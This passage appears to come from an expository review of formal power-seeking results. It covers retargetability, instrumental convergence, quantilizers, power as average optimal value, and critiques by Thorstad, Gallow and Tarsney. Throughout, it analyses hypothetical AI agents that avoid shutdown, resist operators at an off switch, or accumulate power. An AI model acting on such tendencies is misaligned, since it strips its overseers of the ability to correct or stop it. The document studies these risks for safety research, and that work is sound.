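| Boltzmann choice, temperature *T* = 1 | Picks each option with probability proportional to *e* raised to its expected utility divided by *T* | 0.993 | 0.007 | 0.000 |
| Best of *k* draws, *k* = 2 | Draws *k* options at random, possibly with repeats, and takes the best | 0.556 | 0.333 | 0.111 |
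| Satisficing, threshold 3 | Picks at random among options whose expected utility is at least 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Quantilizing, *q* = ½, uniform base | Picks at random from the top fraction *q* of options | 0.667 | 0.333 | 0 |

For every rule except satisficing, death is more probable than the two fruits together in exactly one column, so the fruits are more probable in four arrangements and death in two. The minimizer dies when death is the worst outcome, which happens as often as death is the best.

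The Boltzmann probabilities come from dividing *e*¹⁰ ≈ 22,026, *e*⁵ ≈ 148 and *e*⁰ = 1 by their sum, which gives the best outcome a probability of 0.993 and the second-best 0.007. A higher temperature makes the choice more random. At *T* = 10, death still has a probability of 0.51 when its utility is 10, so the split remains four to two. At *T* = 20, that probability falls to 0.42, so the split becomes six to zero in favour of the fruits.

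Two random draws from three options give nine equally likely ordered pairs. The best option is chosen in five of them, the second-best in three, and the worst in one, where it is drawn twice. The quantilizer starts from a *base distribution* over the options, here one third each, and keeps only the half of that probability with the highest expected utility. The best option's one third makes up two-thirds of that half, and the second-best option makes up the remaining third.

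Satisficing at threshold 3 is the exception because it ties in the first two columns. The fruits lead by two arrangements to none, which still meets the theorem's factor of two.

With a threshold above 5 and up to 10, only the best outcome qualifies, so the satisficer behaves like a maximizer, and the fruits lead in four arrangements and trail in two. With a threshold above 0 and up to 5, the fruits lead in two arrangements and tie in four. With a threshold of 0 or less, everything qualifies, and the fruits lead in all six arrangements with a probability of two-thirds. At every threshold, the fruits lead in at least twice as many arrangements as they trail, as the theorem guarantees.

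Each row of the table sums to 1, apart from rounding, so the average probability of death is one third for all six rules. This follows from the equal averages of copies, as it does for any other EU-determined rule that always chooses one of these three outcomes. For example, a rule that picks the outcome whose utility is closest to 5 chooses death in two of the six arrangements. Tossing a coin to decide between Boltzmann choice and satisficing is another such rule.

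The theorem also applies to agents with limited knowledge, if *C* contains only the options that the agent knows how to bring about. But the factor then depends on those options. If Pac-Man does not know how to reach the apple, his only options are death and the cherry, so *B* contains only one copy of *A*, and the theorem guarantees only an even split instead of a two-to-one majority.

### Rules that lack the property

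The simplest rule that isn't retargetable always picks *A*. Turner and Tadepalli illustrate it with the first move in Montezuma's Revenge, where the player can press up, down, left, right or jump. If the player presses down whatever the reward function is, no permutation of the rewards redirects the choice to the other four actions.

Most biased rules are easier to retarget than this. Suppose Pac-Man maximizes utility after adding a fixed bonus to death. This rule isn't EU-determined, because applying the bonus requires knowing which outcome is death. With utilities 10, 5 and 0 and a bonus of 6, death wins whenever its own utility is 10 or 5, since 5 + 6 is greater than 10. Death therefore wins in four of the orbit's six permutations. With a bonus of 4, the fruits win in four of the six, but in the orbit of (10, 9, 0) death wins in four, because 9 + 4 is greater than 10.

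Any positive bonus breaks the formal property, because some orbits have their two highest utilities closer together than the bonus. But a fixed bonus has no effect when the utilities are far enough apart. In the orbit of (1000, 500, 0), for example, a rule with a bonus of 6 still chooses a fruit in four of the six permutations. A designer who relies on a built-in bias toward *A* therefore needs to know roughly how large the utilities of the other options can get.

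Turner's example of a biased rule is imitation, in which an agent copies demonstrations without consulting a utility function. If people demonstrated the left turn nine times out of ten, the imitator turns left with probability 0.9 under every utility function, so permuting utilities does not redirect it. Turner considers imitation much less likely than utility-based choice to lead to catastrophic behaviour, because it keeps the agent close to what people have done.

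This protection depends on what the demonstrations contain. If most of them show a right turn, no setting favours *A*, so the imitator is trivially retargetable from *A* to *B*. The protection also depends on treating the utility function as the parameter. Suppose the parameter is instead the share of demonstrations that end in each outcome, for example (0.9, 0.1, 0). An imitator that matches these shares favours death only if death's share is above one half. Swapping that share with either fruit's makes that fruit the majority choice, and the two swaps always give different results because only one outcome can have more than half of the total. The imitator is therefore 2-retargetable under this parameter. Imitation is non-retargetable only with respect to changes in the utility function, and someone who controls the demonstrations can still redirect the agent.

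A learning algorithm that never finds a way to reach *B* is also biased toward *A*, but this bias comes from limited capability and may disappear as the algorithm improves.

### Whether milder optimization avoids the tendency

Turner concluded from theorem A.13 that no scheme based only on expected utility escapes the tendency, however clever it is and however gently it optimizes. Turner was responding to the common hope that satisficing is safer than maximizing. A maximizer told to make paperclips might turn the whole world into paperclips, whereas a satisficer could accept any plan that yields at least a hundred. Turner objected that extreme plans are only part of the danger. If most of the plans that yield a hundred paperclips involve gaining power first, an agent that picks among them at random will probably gain power.

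The mathematical part of this claim is correct for every menu on which *B* contains copies of *A*. For example, with one way to die and *k* fruits, every EU-determined rule that always makes a choice picks death with an average probability of 1/(*k* + 1) across settings. Making the rule milder can change the probability of death in individual settings, but not the average.

Satisficing can even be worse than maximizing for a designer who wants *A*. Suppose that *A* is the single outcome in which the agent lets its operators switch it off, and *B* contains a thousand other outcomes. If the designer gives shutdown the highest utility, a maximizer will always choose it, while a satisficer whose threshold all 1,001 outcomes reach will choose it about once in a thousand times. If shutdown is acceptable but not the best outcome, the maximizer will never choose it, and the satisficer will still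 choose it too rarely for this to be much of a safeguard.

However, the theorem alone does not establish the conclusion about danger. Equal averages hold even for an agent that picks an outcome at random, so the tendency does not show that an agent using such a rule pursues anything. Even if *B* involves gaining power, the theorem does not determine how much power the agent would take. Thorstad finds the same gap in the 2021 result.

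Turner's claim also does not cover designs that combine mild optimization with a preference for particular options, because such rules are not based only on expected utility. Quantilizers, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016 as a safer alternative to maximizers, were meant to work this way. Their base distribution can give more weight to options that the designer has reason to trust.

At Pac-Man's fork, suppose that the base distribution gives death a probability of 0.8 and each fruit 0.1. The value of *q* now makes a large difference:

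| Fraction kept | Arrangements that favour death | Arrangements that favour the fruits |
|---|---|---|
| *q* = 0.5 | 6 | 0 |
| *q* = 0.3 | 4 | 2 |
| *q* = 0.1 | 2 | 4 |

When *q* = 0.5 and death is the worst outcome, the two fruits fill 0.2 of the 0.5 and death fills the other 0.3, so death is still more likely than the fruits. When *q* = 0.1, the best outcome fills the whole fraction, and the quantilizer acts as a maximizer. The strength of optimization has no effect on the average for an EU-determined rule, but for a quantilizer it determines whether the rule follows the base distribution or the utility function. Milder optimization can therefore help if the base distribution already favours *A*.

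Turner also warned that if the base distribution mostly produces dull plans, the operators of such an agent will probably discard those and run it again until something interesting comes up. Suppose that 90% of the plans do nothing, 2% are useful and safe, and 8% are useful but involve seeking power. The base distribution looks safe, but 80% of the plans the operators keep involve seeking power. The base distribution therefore has to be safe among the plans that people would keep.

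### An unproved conjecture about quantilizers

Turner and Tadepalli proved the tendency for quantilizers only with a uniform base distribution. They conjectured that it also holds whenever every option in *B* has at least as high a base probability as every option in *A*. They also conjectured that the result extends from single utility functions to probability distributions over them, an extension that proposition A.11 already covers for its other rules.

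The first part is true at Pac-Man's fork. If no outcome has a lower base probability than death, death can fill more than half of the top fraction only when it is strictly the best outcome. Swapping its utility with either fruit's then makes that fruit the best outcome, so the fruit fills more than half of the top fraction instead.

As stated, however, the conjecture is false in general, because it places no condition on options outside *A* and *B*. Let *A* be certain death and *B* a certain cherry. The menu also includes two gambles, an even chance of death or an apple and an even chance of a cherry or an apple. The death–cherry swap exchanges the two gambles, so it leaves the menu unchanged, and *B* contains one copy of *A*. Now give death and the cherry base probabilities of 0.2 each, the cherry-or-apple gamble 0.6 and the death-or-apple gamble 0. This meets the conjecture's condition.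 With *q* = 0.1, the quantilizer takes the best of the three options that have any base probability:

| Death | Cherry | Apple | Cherry-or-apple gamble | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 0 | 3 | death |
| 10 | 0 | 6 | 3 | death |
| 6 | 10 | 0 | 5 | cherry |
| 0 | 10 | 6 | 8 | cherry |
| 6 | 0 | 10 | 5 | death |
| 0 | 6 | 10 | 8 | gamble |

Death wins three times and the cherry twice, contrary to the conjecture that the cherry should win at least as often. The gamble wins the last row, which the cherry would need to win to balance the row above. If the two gambles had equal base probabilities, the death–cherry swap would leave the base distribution unchanged and the tendency would return. A corrected conjecture would therefore need either a similar condition on the rest of the menu or a menu with only *A* and *B*.

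## From more options to power

The counting theorem compares two sets of outcomes, and power does not appear in it. Turner and Tadepalli get from the theorem to power with an argument that runs roughly as follows:

1. The procedure is retargetable from *A* to *B*.
2. *B* is larger than *A* because the agent can reach the outcomes in *B* only by staying alive or keeping its options open.
3. Staying alive and keeping options open are ways of seeking power.
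4. So the procedure seeks power under most settings of its parameter.

All of this looks harmless at Pac-Man's fork, where he has to survive the next move to reach either fruit or do anything else.

*B* can be larger without giving Pac-Man more control, though. Suppose he takes one of three closed boxes and the game ends. *A* contains one box and *B* contains the other two. A maximizer is 2-retargetable from *A* to *B*, exactly as at the fork, and takes a box from *B* in two-thirds of the arrangements. But a box from *B* gives him no more control than the box in *A* does. The two boxes were grouped arbitrarily, whereas the two fruits at the fork both lie beyond the same first move, which leaves Pac-Man with a choice still to make.

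### Power as average optimal value

Turner and colleagues start from the philosophical view that power is the ability to achieve a range of goals. In a Markov decision process, a reward function *R* can represent a goal. The *optimal value* *V*\*(*s*, γ) is the largest total discounted reward under *R* that an agent starting in state *s* can expect to collect, where γ is the discount rate. Averaging this value over many reward functions gives a first measure of power.

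This measure has two defects. It credits the agent with the reward of the state it is already in, over which it has no control, and it usually grows without limit as γ approaches 1. The final definition removes both:

Power(*s*, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × the average over *R* of [*V*\*(*s*, γ) − *R*(*s*)].

An agent that enters a shutdown state can never leave it. If the state's reward is *r*, the agent collects *r* + γ*r* + γ²*r* + …, which adds up to *r*/(1 − γ). Subtracting the current reward leaves γ*r*/(1 − γ), and multiplying by the factor in front, (1 − γ)/γ, gives *r*. If every state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, *r* averages ½, so the power of the shutdown state is ½.

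An agent that can either stay in its current state forever or move to a neighbour and stay there can secure the larger of two random rewards, which averages ⅔. If it has to come straight back after visiting the neighbour, its power is (⅔ + γ/2)/(1 + γ), or about 0.59 when γ is 0.9. So the measure depends on what the agent can do with its options as well as on how many it has.

An action seeks more power than another if the states it leads to have at least as much power on average. This definition is weak and comparative, so an agent that walks past a cliff seeks power compared with one that walks off it. Moves that the agent can easily undo barely change its power. If two states can each reach the other in one step, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, their power differs by at most 1 − γ, which is 0.01 for a patient agent with γ = 0.99.

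Power also depends on which reward functions are averaged. If they all reward only the shutdown state, that state has the most power. Turner and colleagues therefore count permutations here too. If one state's options contain a copy of another's, then in every orbit, at least as many distributions over reward functions give the first state more power than the second as give it less.

The definition assumes that the agent will act optimally once it reaches a state, which fits badly with a theory meant to avoid assuming optimality. Some policy picks the winning lottery ticket, but nobody would say that buying a ticket gives someone the power to win. Turner and colleagues give a more formal example. From one state, half of the actions lead to one ending and half to another. A second state can lead to three endings, but two of them each require one specific action out of an astronomically large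 number. The definition tends to give the second state more power. An agent that learns by trial and error will almost certainly never find the two rare actions, so the first state is more useful to it.

They offer a variant that replaces the optimal policy with the best one the agent knows. But Turner and Tadepalli kept optimal value in their definition of what it means for a trained policy to seek power. Under that definition, an incompetent agent can seek power by moving to a position it cannot exploit.

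### From one half to three quarters

In the small map that Turner and colleagues used to introduce copies, the agent starts at a junction. It can shut down permanently, enter a room on the left or enter a room on the right, and it can never return. It can rest forever in either of the two states on the right, but in only one of the two on the left. Counting shutdown, there are four resting states.

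The central theorem of that work concerns agents that maximize their average reward per step over unlimited time, so rewards collected before they settle into a long-run behaviour make no difference. It compares two sets of long-run behaviours, such as resting in one state or cycling between two. If the larger set contains a copy of the smaller, and no other useful behaviour shares states with either, then for every reward function, at least as many variants favour the larger set as favour the smaller. A corollary is that, because shutdown is a single resting state and the agent can reach others, ending up somewhere else is at least as good as shutting down in at least half of the variants.

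A single swap guarantees one half, and Turner and Tadepalli's stronger theorem raises this guarantee when there are more copies. If turning right leads to 500 copies of the options that turning left leads to, then right is better for at least 500 times as many reward functions as left is.

In the junction environment, we can swap shutdown's reward with that of each of the three other resting states, just as we could swap death's utility with that of each fruit. The maximizer is therefore 3-retargetable away from shutdown, so avoiding shutdown is at least as good as shutting down in at least three quarters of the variants, up from the earlier guarantee of one half.

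The exact share is between 75% and 80% when all the rewards differ. Shutdown has the highest reward of the four resting states in a quarter of the variants. In some of these, the agent does better than shutting down by cycling between the left-hand room's resting state and a neighbour with a higher reward than shutdown.

The three-quarters guarantee extends to satisficers, Boltzmann choosers and the other EU-determined rules if the menu contains only the four resting states. If the agent can also cycle between states, the swaps change the menu. For example, swapping shutdown with a state on the right would turn a cycle between the two right-hand states into a cycle in and out of shutdown, which is impossible. The general theorem for EU-determined rules then doesn't apply, but the argument for maximizers still works.

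Even for maximizers, the action that leads to more power is not always optimal for most reward functions. Turner and colleagues describe an environment in which one move opens up three possible long-run behaviours and another opens up only two of those three. With independent, uniformly random rewards, the first move leads to a power of ¾ and the second to ⅔. But the first is optimal with probability only ⅓ and the second with probability ⅔, because the second is a more direct route to the two behaviours they share.

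So tending to be optimal and tending to give more power need separate proofs. They occur together at a fork where each branch leads to outcomes the other cannot reach, if one branch's long-run behaviours contain a copy of the other's. Turner and colleagues think such forks are reasonably common where actions are irreversible. Shutdown is the clearest example, since an agent can never leave it.

### Choosing moves and choosing destinations

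Suppose Pac-Man must get through a corridor with ten junctions. Each junction offers four moves, and three of them lead straight into a ghost. If he moves at random, he gets through with probability (¼)¹⁰, or less than one in a million. Now suppose he picks a final state at random and then makes whatever moves lead there. There are 1,000 final states, of which 30 are deaths in the corridor, one for each deadly move. The other 970 lie beyond the corridor, so he gets through 97% of the time.

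Both versions of Pac-Man choose at random, without preferring to stay alive, but one chooses among actions and the other among outcomes. Turner and Tadepalli compare this to the difference between turning a steering wheel at random and driving to a random destination.

Retargetability has the same ambiguity. Suppose every first action in Montezuma's Revenge except down were fatal. A player that maximizes a reward attached to the first action itself is 4-retargetable from down to the other four actions, so under most reward functions it dies at once. A player that maximizes a reward attached to the final outcome will usually climb down, because most of the outcomes it can reach require going down first. The same counting theorem applies to both players, but whether they usually die or survive depends on whether the parameter assigns values to actions or to outcomes.

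Short-sighted agents are closer to the first case. With γ = 0, an agent at the junction considers only the reward of the next state, which is shutdown or the entrance to one of the two rooms. It chooses shutdown in a third of the variants with different rewards, while an agent that maximizes long-run average reward does so in a fifth to a quarter. The two rooms are also equally attractive to the short-sighted agent, although the one on the right offers more options.

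The argument about power therefore needs a procedure that is retargetable over final outcomes. Turner and Tadepalli list retargetability over actions among the cases where their results are less worrying, and add that it is less useful in practice. Someone who wants a room cleaned cares about the state of the room, and wants a machine that can work out the movements for itself. This is a good reason to expect people to build agents that are retargetable over outcomes, but it does not settle how far ahead those agents will look.

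### Useful, pursued, and pursued at any cost

Bostrom's well-known statement of instrumental convergence moves from the claim that certain things would help with most goals to the claim that most intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Thorstad separates three claims that are easy to run together:

- **Goal realization.** Some things would make an agent more likely to achieve its final goal, for a wide range of goals and situations.
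- **Goal pursuit.** A wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue these things.
- **Catastrophic goal pursuit.** They would be likely to pursue them to a degree that, if they succeeded, would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

Thorstad, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, had already distinguished the first claim from what Bostrom infers from it. The later paper uses the example of money, which would help Thorstad achieve many goals. But Thorstad would not rob a bank, even if guaranteed to get away with it, because Thorstad also cares about other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Most people pursue some money and influence, but very few try to rule the world.

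Thorstad objects that the 2021 theorems shift the premise. The argument for existential risk depends on catastrophic goal pursuit, but the theorems are about avoiding shutdown. Thorstad thinks they naturally support a later claim in the argument, that an agent whose goals would disempower humanity is likely to resist attempts to switch it off. That would answer the objection that people can always unplug a dangerous system, but it would not explain why the system was dangerous.

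Thorstad considers two ways to close the gap. The first is that keeping options open takes resources, so an agent might take as many resources as possible and stop humans from using theirs to close off its options. But an agent can value options, as people do, without valuing them enough to cause a catastrophe. The second is that the theorems already show agents seeking power. But power in the 2021 sense means being well placed to achieve one's own goals, whatever they are, so an agent can seek it to save the whales or drink green tea.

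Part of this charge has a good answer, which is that the theorems do not assume the agent already has goals that would disempower anyone. They cover every reward function, including ones that reward only harmless things. If an agent with a harmless goal resists being switched off, its operators have a problem even though the agent had no earlier wish to dominate anyone.

The bank example is also less damaging to the theorems than to Bostrom's informal inference. An agent's utility function can include its scruples, because outcomes can record how the agent brought them about. When a theorem counts the utility functions under which an agent avoids shutdown, the agent's choice already takes into account everything it cares about. In that sense the theorems do concern pursuit. A defender could still worry that scruples make power less attractive on balance. *Will artificial agents pursue power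 by default?* responds to this worry by assuming that, for someone who knows nothing about an agent's preferences, a built-in aversion to seeking power is no more probable than a built-in attraction to it. Tarsney wrote this before Thorstad's 2026 paper, and describes the assumption as natural but in need of more work.

Nothing comparable supports the step to catastrophe. In the junction environment, an agent avoids shutdown by walking into a room with two states. The theorem does not distinguish between an agent that steps around an off switch and one that overpowers everybody who might press it. Turner and colleagues conjecture that patient optimal agents would accumulate resources at the expense of other agents, but they call this an extrapolation and say they do not yet formally understand when or why such agents would disempower others. Thorstad is right that proving a result about avoiding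 shutdown does not prove that conjecture.

### What random desires favour

The environments in these theorems are simple and symmetric. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow considers what agents with random goals would do in other kinds of decision. Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose goals are unknown, and assigns a random number to each complete way the world could go to represent how much Sia would like it. The numbers are independent, and their distributions are all symmetric around the same average.

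One result seems to contradict Turner and Tadepalli, but it concerns pairs of acts, whereas the counting theorem compares death with two fruits together. In any one-off decision, Sia is exactly as likely to prefer one act to another as the reverse, however the acts differ. Sia prefers death to the cherry half the time and death to the apple half the time, but prefers death to both only a third of the time. Sia can be equally likely to prefer either plan in any pair of complete plans and still be very likely to take a particular first step, if most of the plans begin with it.

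Gallow reaches the same conclusion for decisions that unfold over time. Suppose Sia sees a new prize each day and can either take it, which ends the game, or wait. If there are ten prizes and Sia's desires for each follow the same distribution, the first prize is the favourite one time in ten, so Sia waits on the first day nine times out of ten. This bias towards choices that allow more choices later is the part of Gallow's account closest to the power-seeking theorems.

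Gallow also finds a bias towards acts that leave less to chance. With normally distributed desires, the expected utility of a coin flip between two worlds varies only about 71% as much as the utility of a single world, because high and low values partly cancel out. A certain outcome is therefore more likely to be the best of several options, and also the worst. In the earlier example of the two fruit machines, Pac-Man usually chose certain death for the same reason, as each machine mixed a good fruit with a bad one. Finally, Gallow finds that Sia will often be more likely to keep its desires than to change them, because if it keeps them, its later choices will serve what it wants now.

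Gallow finds no general bias towards acquiring resources, developing technology or improving one's own intelligence. If anything, the bias against chance counts against self-improvement, because an agent that makes itself smarter knows less about what it will later do. The biases can also oppose each other. In an online discussion of a draft, Gallow agreed that an early action may be attractive because it opens up more plans but unattractive because those plans are less predictable, and did not know which effect would be stronger in the case under discussion.

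Even the bias towards more choices does not always favour survival. Suppose Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game with Sia alive, or play Russian roulette, with one chance in six of dying. If it survives, it gets the same choice again. Many plans begin with roulette and only one begins with the safe option, so if Sia's desires are random, it will probably play.

The bias towards options may not favour getting rid of humans either. Humans might reduce Sia's future choices by threatening it, but other agents also force decisions on Sia that it would never face alone, so a world without them might contain fewer choices. A plan to eliminate humanity would also depend on how people responded, which leaves a lot to chance. And an outcome can be unlikely even when there is a bias towards it. Gallow points out that someone asked for a number between one and a billion is more likely to say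 500,000,000 than 456,034, but is unlikely to say either.

The roulette example depends on the rule that the safe option ends the game. In most situations, an agent that survives today still has choices tomorrow. Suppose instead that both options lead to the same later choice among nine outcomes, except that roulette kills Sia one time in six, and that Sia doesn't care how it reaches an outcome. The safe option is then better whenever Sia prefers the best of the nine outcomes to death, which happens nine times in ten if its desires for all ten follow the same distribution. So the link between staying alive and having options is fairly robust, and Gallow's example mainly shows that it depends on the decision. The point about humans is harder to answer, because whether removing them would give an agent more or fewer options depends on facts that none of these models include.

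### Ranking positions by power

Gallow also objects that some definitions make the value of power trivial. If power means the ability to pursue one's ends without giving anything up, then it is useful in the same trivial sense that free birthday candles are. An agent can also want something without being willing to do what it takes to get it. Being a billionaire would help Gallow with many goals, but Gallow probably won't try to become one because it would take too much time.

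Tarsney answers by making the claims precise in finite decision trees. A *random agent* maximizes expected utility, and its utility function comes from a distribution that meets three conditions: swapping utilities among outcomes never changes the probability, no region of possible utility functions has probability zero, and the agent is almost certain to care about something. Unlike Gallow's set-up, these conditions do not require the utilities of different outcomes to be independent.

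A way of ranking positions can then be instrumentally convergent in three strengths. It is *weakly* convergent if a random agent choosing between two positions is at least as likely to take the higher-ranked one, *strictly* convergent if it is more likely to, and *absolutely* convergent if it does so with probability 1. The result has to hold for every distribution that meets the conditions. Tarsney tests four definitions of power:

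| A position gives more power than another if | A random agent choosing between them |
|---|---|
| it offers all the same lotteries, and others besides | is more likely to take it |
| the other's lotteries all lie strictly inside the range it offers, so there is room to improve on them in every direction | takes it with probability 1 |
| it offers relabelled versions of all the other's lotteries, and others besides | is at least as likely to take it |
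| relabelled versions of the other's lotteries all lie strictly inside the range it offers | is more likely to take it |

The definition with relabelled lotteries and no extra room is the closest to Turner and Tadepalli's copies, and it has only the weakest guarantee. Tarsney shows why with a choice between two paths. The first path gives outcomes 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities ½, ⅓ and ⅙. The second offers a choice between the lotteries (⅓, ½, ⅙) and (⅙, ⅔, ⅙). Swapping outcomes 1 and 2 turns the first path's lottery into the first lottery on the second path, so the second path contains a copy and an extra lottery. But an agent takes the first path if it prefers outcome 1 to outcome 2, and the second if it has the opposite preference. The extra lottery therefore doesn't change how likely a random agent is to take either path.

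Where there is room to improve in every direction, Tarsney can also conclude that an agent that cares about anything will accept some small risk of a bad outcome for a chance at the more powerful position. This answers the charge of triviality, although the acceptable risk may be tiny. Survival roughly fits the pattern, since a dead agent has one lottery left and a living agent could usually bring about something close to it by doing nothing. But in most real choices, each option opens some possibilities and closes others, so neither position offers everything that the other does.

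Tarsney proves that no definition of power can avoid this completely. With at least three outcomes, no ranking of all decision trees can both be weakly convergent and have strict preferences that are strictly convergent. The proof uses a choice between two positions, which can be illustrated with death, the cherry and the apple as the outcomes. In one position, Pac-Man can veto one outcome, and the other two then have probability ½ each. In the other, he can boost one outcome to probability ⅗, which leaves ⅕ for each of the others.

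| Utilities | Value of the veto | Value of the boost |
|---|---|---|
| two outcomes worth 1, one worth 0 | 1 | ⅘ |
| one outcome worth 1, two worth 0 | ½ | ⅗ |

An agent that is easy to please takes the veto to guard against the one bad outcome, while an agent that is hard to please takes the boost to get the best chance of the one good outcome. It doesn't matter which outcome is the odd one out, so all the agents in an orbit make the same choice. A maximizer therefore has no orbit-level tendency toward either option, and it isn't retargetable from veto to boost or from boost to veto.

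The 2021 definition assigns every state a number, but only after someone has chosen which reward functions to average over. The ranking of the veto and the boost would reverse if the distribution were made up of agents that are hard to please instead of agents that are easy to please. So someone who wants to use power to predict an agent's behaviour would already have to know something about its goals.

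A defender can reply that this knowledge may be fairly modest, since knowing whether an agent is content with most outcomes or with very few takes much less information than knowing which outcomes it wants. Tarsney adds that exact probabilities matter little when the stakes are high, since even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power would be alarming. That is true, but a 50% chance for a random agent applies to a real agent only if the real agent's goals resemble random ones, and Tarsney does not argue that they do.

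### Absolute power and other people's power

Prediction becomes easier when an agent has a good chance of gaining what Tarsney calls absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Whatever an agent that maximizes expected utility wants, no position is better for it, so the trade-offs that made the veto and the boost incomparable disappear. Real agents will never have absolute power, but near-absolute power is almost as attractive because small changes in the available lotteries make only small changes in expected utility.

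How much an agent would risk for absolute power depends on what it already has. On a scale where a failed attempt is worth 0 and the agent's best outcome is worth 1, an agent that expects 0.3 without trying has reason to try if its chance of success is above 30%. An agent that expects 0.95 needs a chance above 95%. Tarsney expects most agents with a good chance of near-absolute power to be strongly tempted, unless they already expect something very desirable or the attempt has serious drawbacks. In a world like the present one, where many agents check each other and none can hope for complete control, knowing that power is generally useful may not help much in predicting what any of them will do.

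A person can have absolute power in this sense without anyone else losing power. Tarsney imagines a group of friends ordering a pizza, each willing to accept any topping another suggests. Each of them can bring about any possible order, so each has absolute power over the pizza. Conflict starts when they want different toppings and stop giving way, because one person can then get a particular pizza only if the others cannot block it. The same conflict arises over control of an off switch when the operators want to use it and the agent prefers to keep running. Tarsney leaves to future work the question of when, more generally, seeking power means taking it from others.

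## Training processes as decision procedures

A maximizer uses its utility function every time it chooses, but a trained neural network usually has no such function to use. Its designers used a reward function to adjust the network's weights and then deployed the network without it, so swapping two rewards afterwards does not change what the network does. For such agents, Turner and Tadepalli apply the definition to the training process, which takes a reward function as its parameter θ and returns a policy.

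Training involves chance, so two runs on the same reward function can produce different policies. Here, *f*(*X* | θ) is the probability that a policy trained on θ brings about an outcome in *X*, averaged over runs. If nine in ten runs produce a Pac-Man that eats the cherry and the rest produce one that walks into the ghost, then *f*(*B* | θ) = 0.9 and *f*(*A* | θ) = 0.1.

Retargetability is then a property of the training process, while power-seeking is a property of the policy. Even if a trained policy is a fixed list of button presses that nobody can redirect, the training process is still retargetable if other rewards would have produced a suitably different list.

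### A criterion for training

Turner had stated a sufficient condition for training processes before the 2022 paper appeared. Suppose that *B* contains *n* copies of *A*, through the swaps φ₁, …, φₙ, and that the set of reward functions includes every permutation of its members. The criterion requires, for every reward function θ in the set and every swap φᵢ, that

*f*(φᵢ·*A* | φᵢ·θ) ≥ *f*(*A* | θ).

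Training on the swapped rewards must produce the copy of *A* at least as often as training on the original rewards produces *A*. If it does, at least *n* times as many reward functions in each orbit favour *B* as favour *A*.

The proof is short when *A* and *B* cover all outcomes and the copies do not overlap. If θ favours *A*, *A* has probability above ½. After the swap φᵢ, the *i*-th copy has probability above ½, so φᵢ·θ favours *B*. Only one copy can have probability above ½ at a given setting, so two different swaps never produce the same setting. The process is therefore *n*-retargetable, and the counting theorem applies.

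The criterion is an inequality that rules out only a bias toward *A*, so training can still be biased toward *B*. Turner's example of a process that should pass is training a simulated robot to move right by giving it more reward the further right it gets. Rewarding movement in a different direction should produce a robot that moves that way just as reliably.

Turner also pointed out that this argument requires less symmetry in the environment than the theorems about optimal policies do. If two branches of a maze differ only after step 50, and training episodes stop at step 50, the difference cannot affect which policy training produces.

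### A five-armed bandit

Turner and Tadepalli's simplest learning problem is a *bandit*, named after the slot machine. The agent has five arms to pull, and each always gives the same reward, so the agent learns an arm's exact reward from a single pull. *A* contains the first arm and *B* the other four. Training lasts 100 trials. On most trials the agent pulls the arm with the highest estimated reward, but with probability ε it tries one of the other four at random. After training, the policy always pulls the arm with the highest estimate.

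The danger is that the agent never tries the best arm. At worst, that arm is never the current favourite, so each trial has only an ε/4 chance of including it. The probability of learning to pull the best arm is therefore at least

1 − (1 − ε/4)¹⁰⁰,

which is about 0.92 when ε = 0.1.

Turner and Tadepalli use this bound to show that the process is 4-retargetable. If training favours the first arm, that arm must have the strictly highest reward. Swapping its reward with another arm's makes the other arm the best, and training then almost always finds it. There are four such swaps, and each puts the highest reward on a different arm, so at least four times as many reward functions favour *B* as favour *A*.

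The result can hold even when the agent is not good at finding the best arm. With ε = 0.01, the same bound guarantees only a 0.22 probability of finding it. But if all five arms start with the same estimate, the agent can tell them apart only by their rewards, so swapping two arms' rewards swaps the probabilities of learning those arms. This satisfies Turner's criterion for any ε and any number of trials.

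Equal starting estimates matter, although Turner and Tadepalli's set-up allows any. Suppose the first arm starts with a very high estimate and the others with very low ones, and two arms tie for the best reward. If the first arm is one of the two, the agent settles on it immediately. With ε = 0.1, it discovers the other with probability 0.92 and then picks between them at random, so it ends up on the first arm in 0.08 + 0.92/2 = 54% of runs. The first arm belongs to the tied pair in four of the ten arrangements, so *B* leads by only six to four.

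Turner and Tadepalli also conjecture that, under mild conditions, a procedure that has the tendency in the limit of infinite training already has it after some finite time. The conditions must exclude cases like the following. Suppose that *t* steps of training produce the earlier maximizer with a bonus of 1/*t* for death. For any three different utilities, the bonus eventually becomes too small to matter. But any positive bonus breaks the tendency in some orbits, so no single training time is long enough for all orbits.

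### Outcomes that are hard to find

Turner describes a case in which the outcomes are far from symmetric. An agent has a trillion actions. Two of them lead to chocolate, half of the rest lead to candy, and the remainder lead to a hug. A perfect maximizer can select any of the three outcomes equally easily, so it is 2-retargetable from candy to chocolate and hugs.

An agent that learns by trial and error would need about 350 billion random tries to have an even chance of finding the chocolate. With far fewer, it almost always ends up with the better of candy and a hug. Candy wins in three of the six arrangements of three different rewards, so the two-to-one majority shrinks to an even split. In a comparison between candy and chocolate alone, candy wins almost every time. With unlimited training, the agent finds all three, and the two-to-one majority returns.

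### Leaving the first room of Montezuma's Revenge

Montezuma's Revenge has the same difficulty on a larger scale. The player starts in a room with ladders, traps and a key, and needs the key to open a door and leave. Turner and Tadepalli ask whether an agent will leave this room within 1,000 steps, for most ways of rewarding what it has achieved by the end.

The argument starts with an ideal agent that can bring about any reachable final screen and picks the one with the highest reward. Some final screens are possible only if the player has left the first room. These far outnumber the others, because they can show many more rooms, scores and inventories. If the reward function can give any number to any screen, the screens that don't require leaving can swap rewards with separate, equally large groups of screens that do. For example, if 1,000 screens don't require leaving and 50,500 do, there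 are 50 such groups, so at least 50 times as many reward functions would make the agent leave as would make it stay. The count may understate how often the agent leaves, because a player who goes out, comes back and waits might end on a screen that doesn't require leaving.

Most of these reward functions would look like random noise to a person. Turner and Tadepalli therefore consider a more realistic kind, which gives a fixed reward for each key, sword, torch and amulet the player holds at the end, so there are only four numbers to permute. A player who stays can finish with the key or with nothing, while a player who leaves can finish with just a sword, just a torch or just an amulet. Swapping the key's reward with each of the other three gives a factor of 3. Four different positive rewards have 24 arrangements, and the key is the most valuable item in six of them, while one of the other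 items is in the remaining 18.

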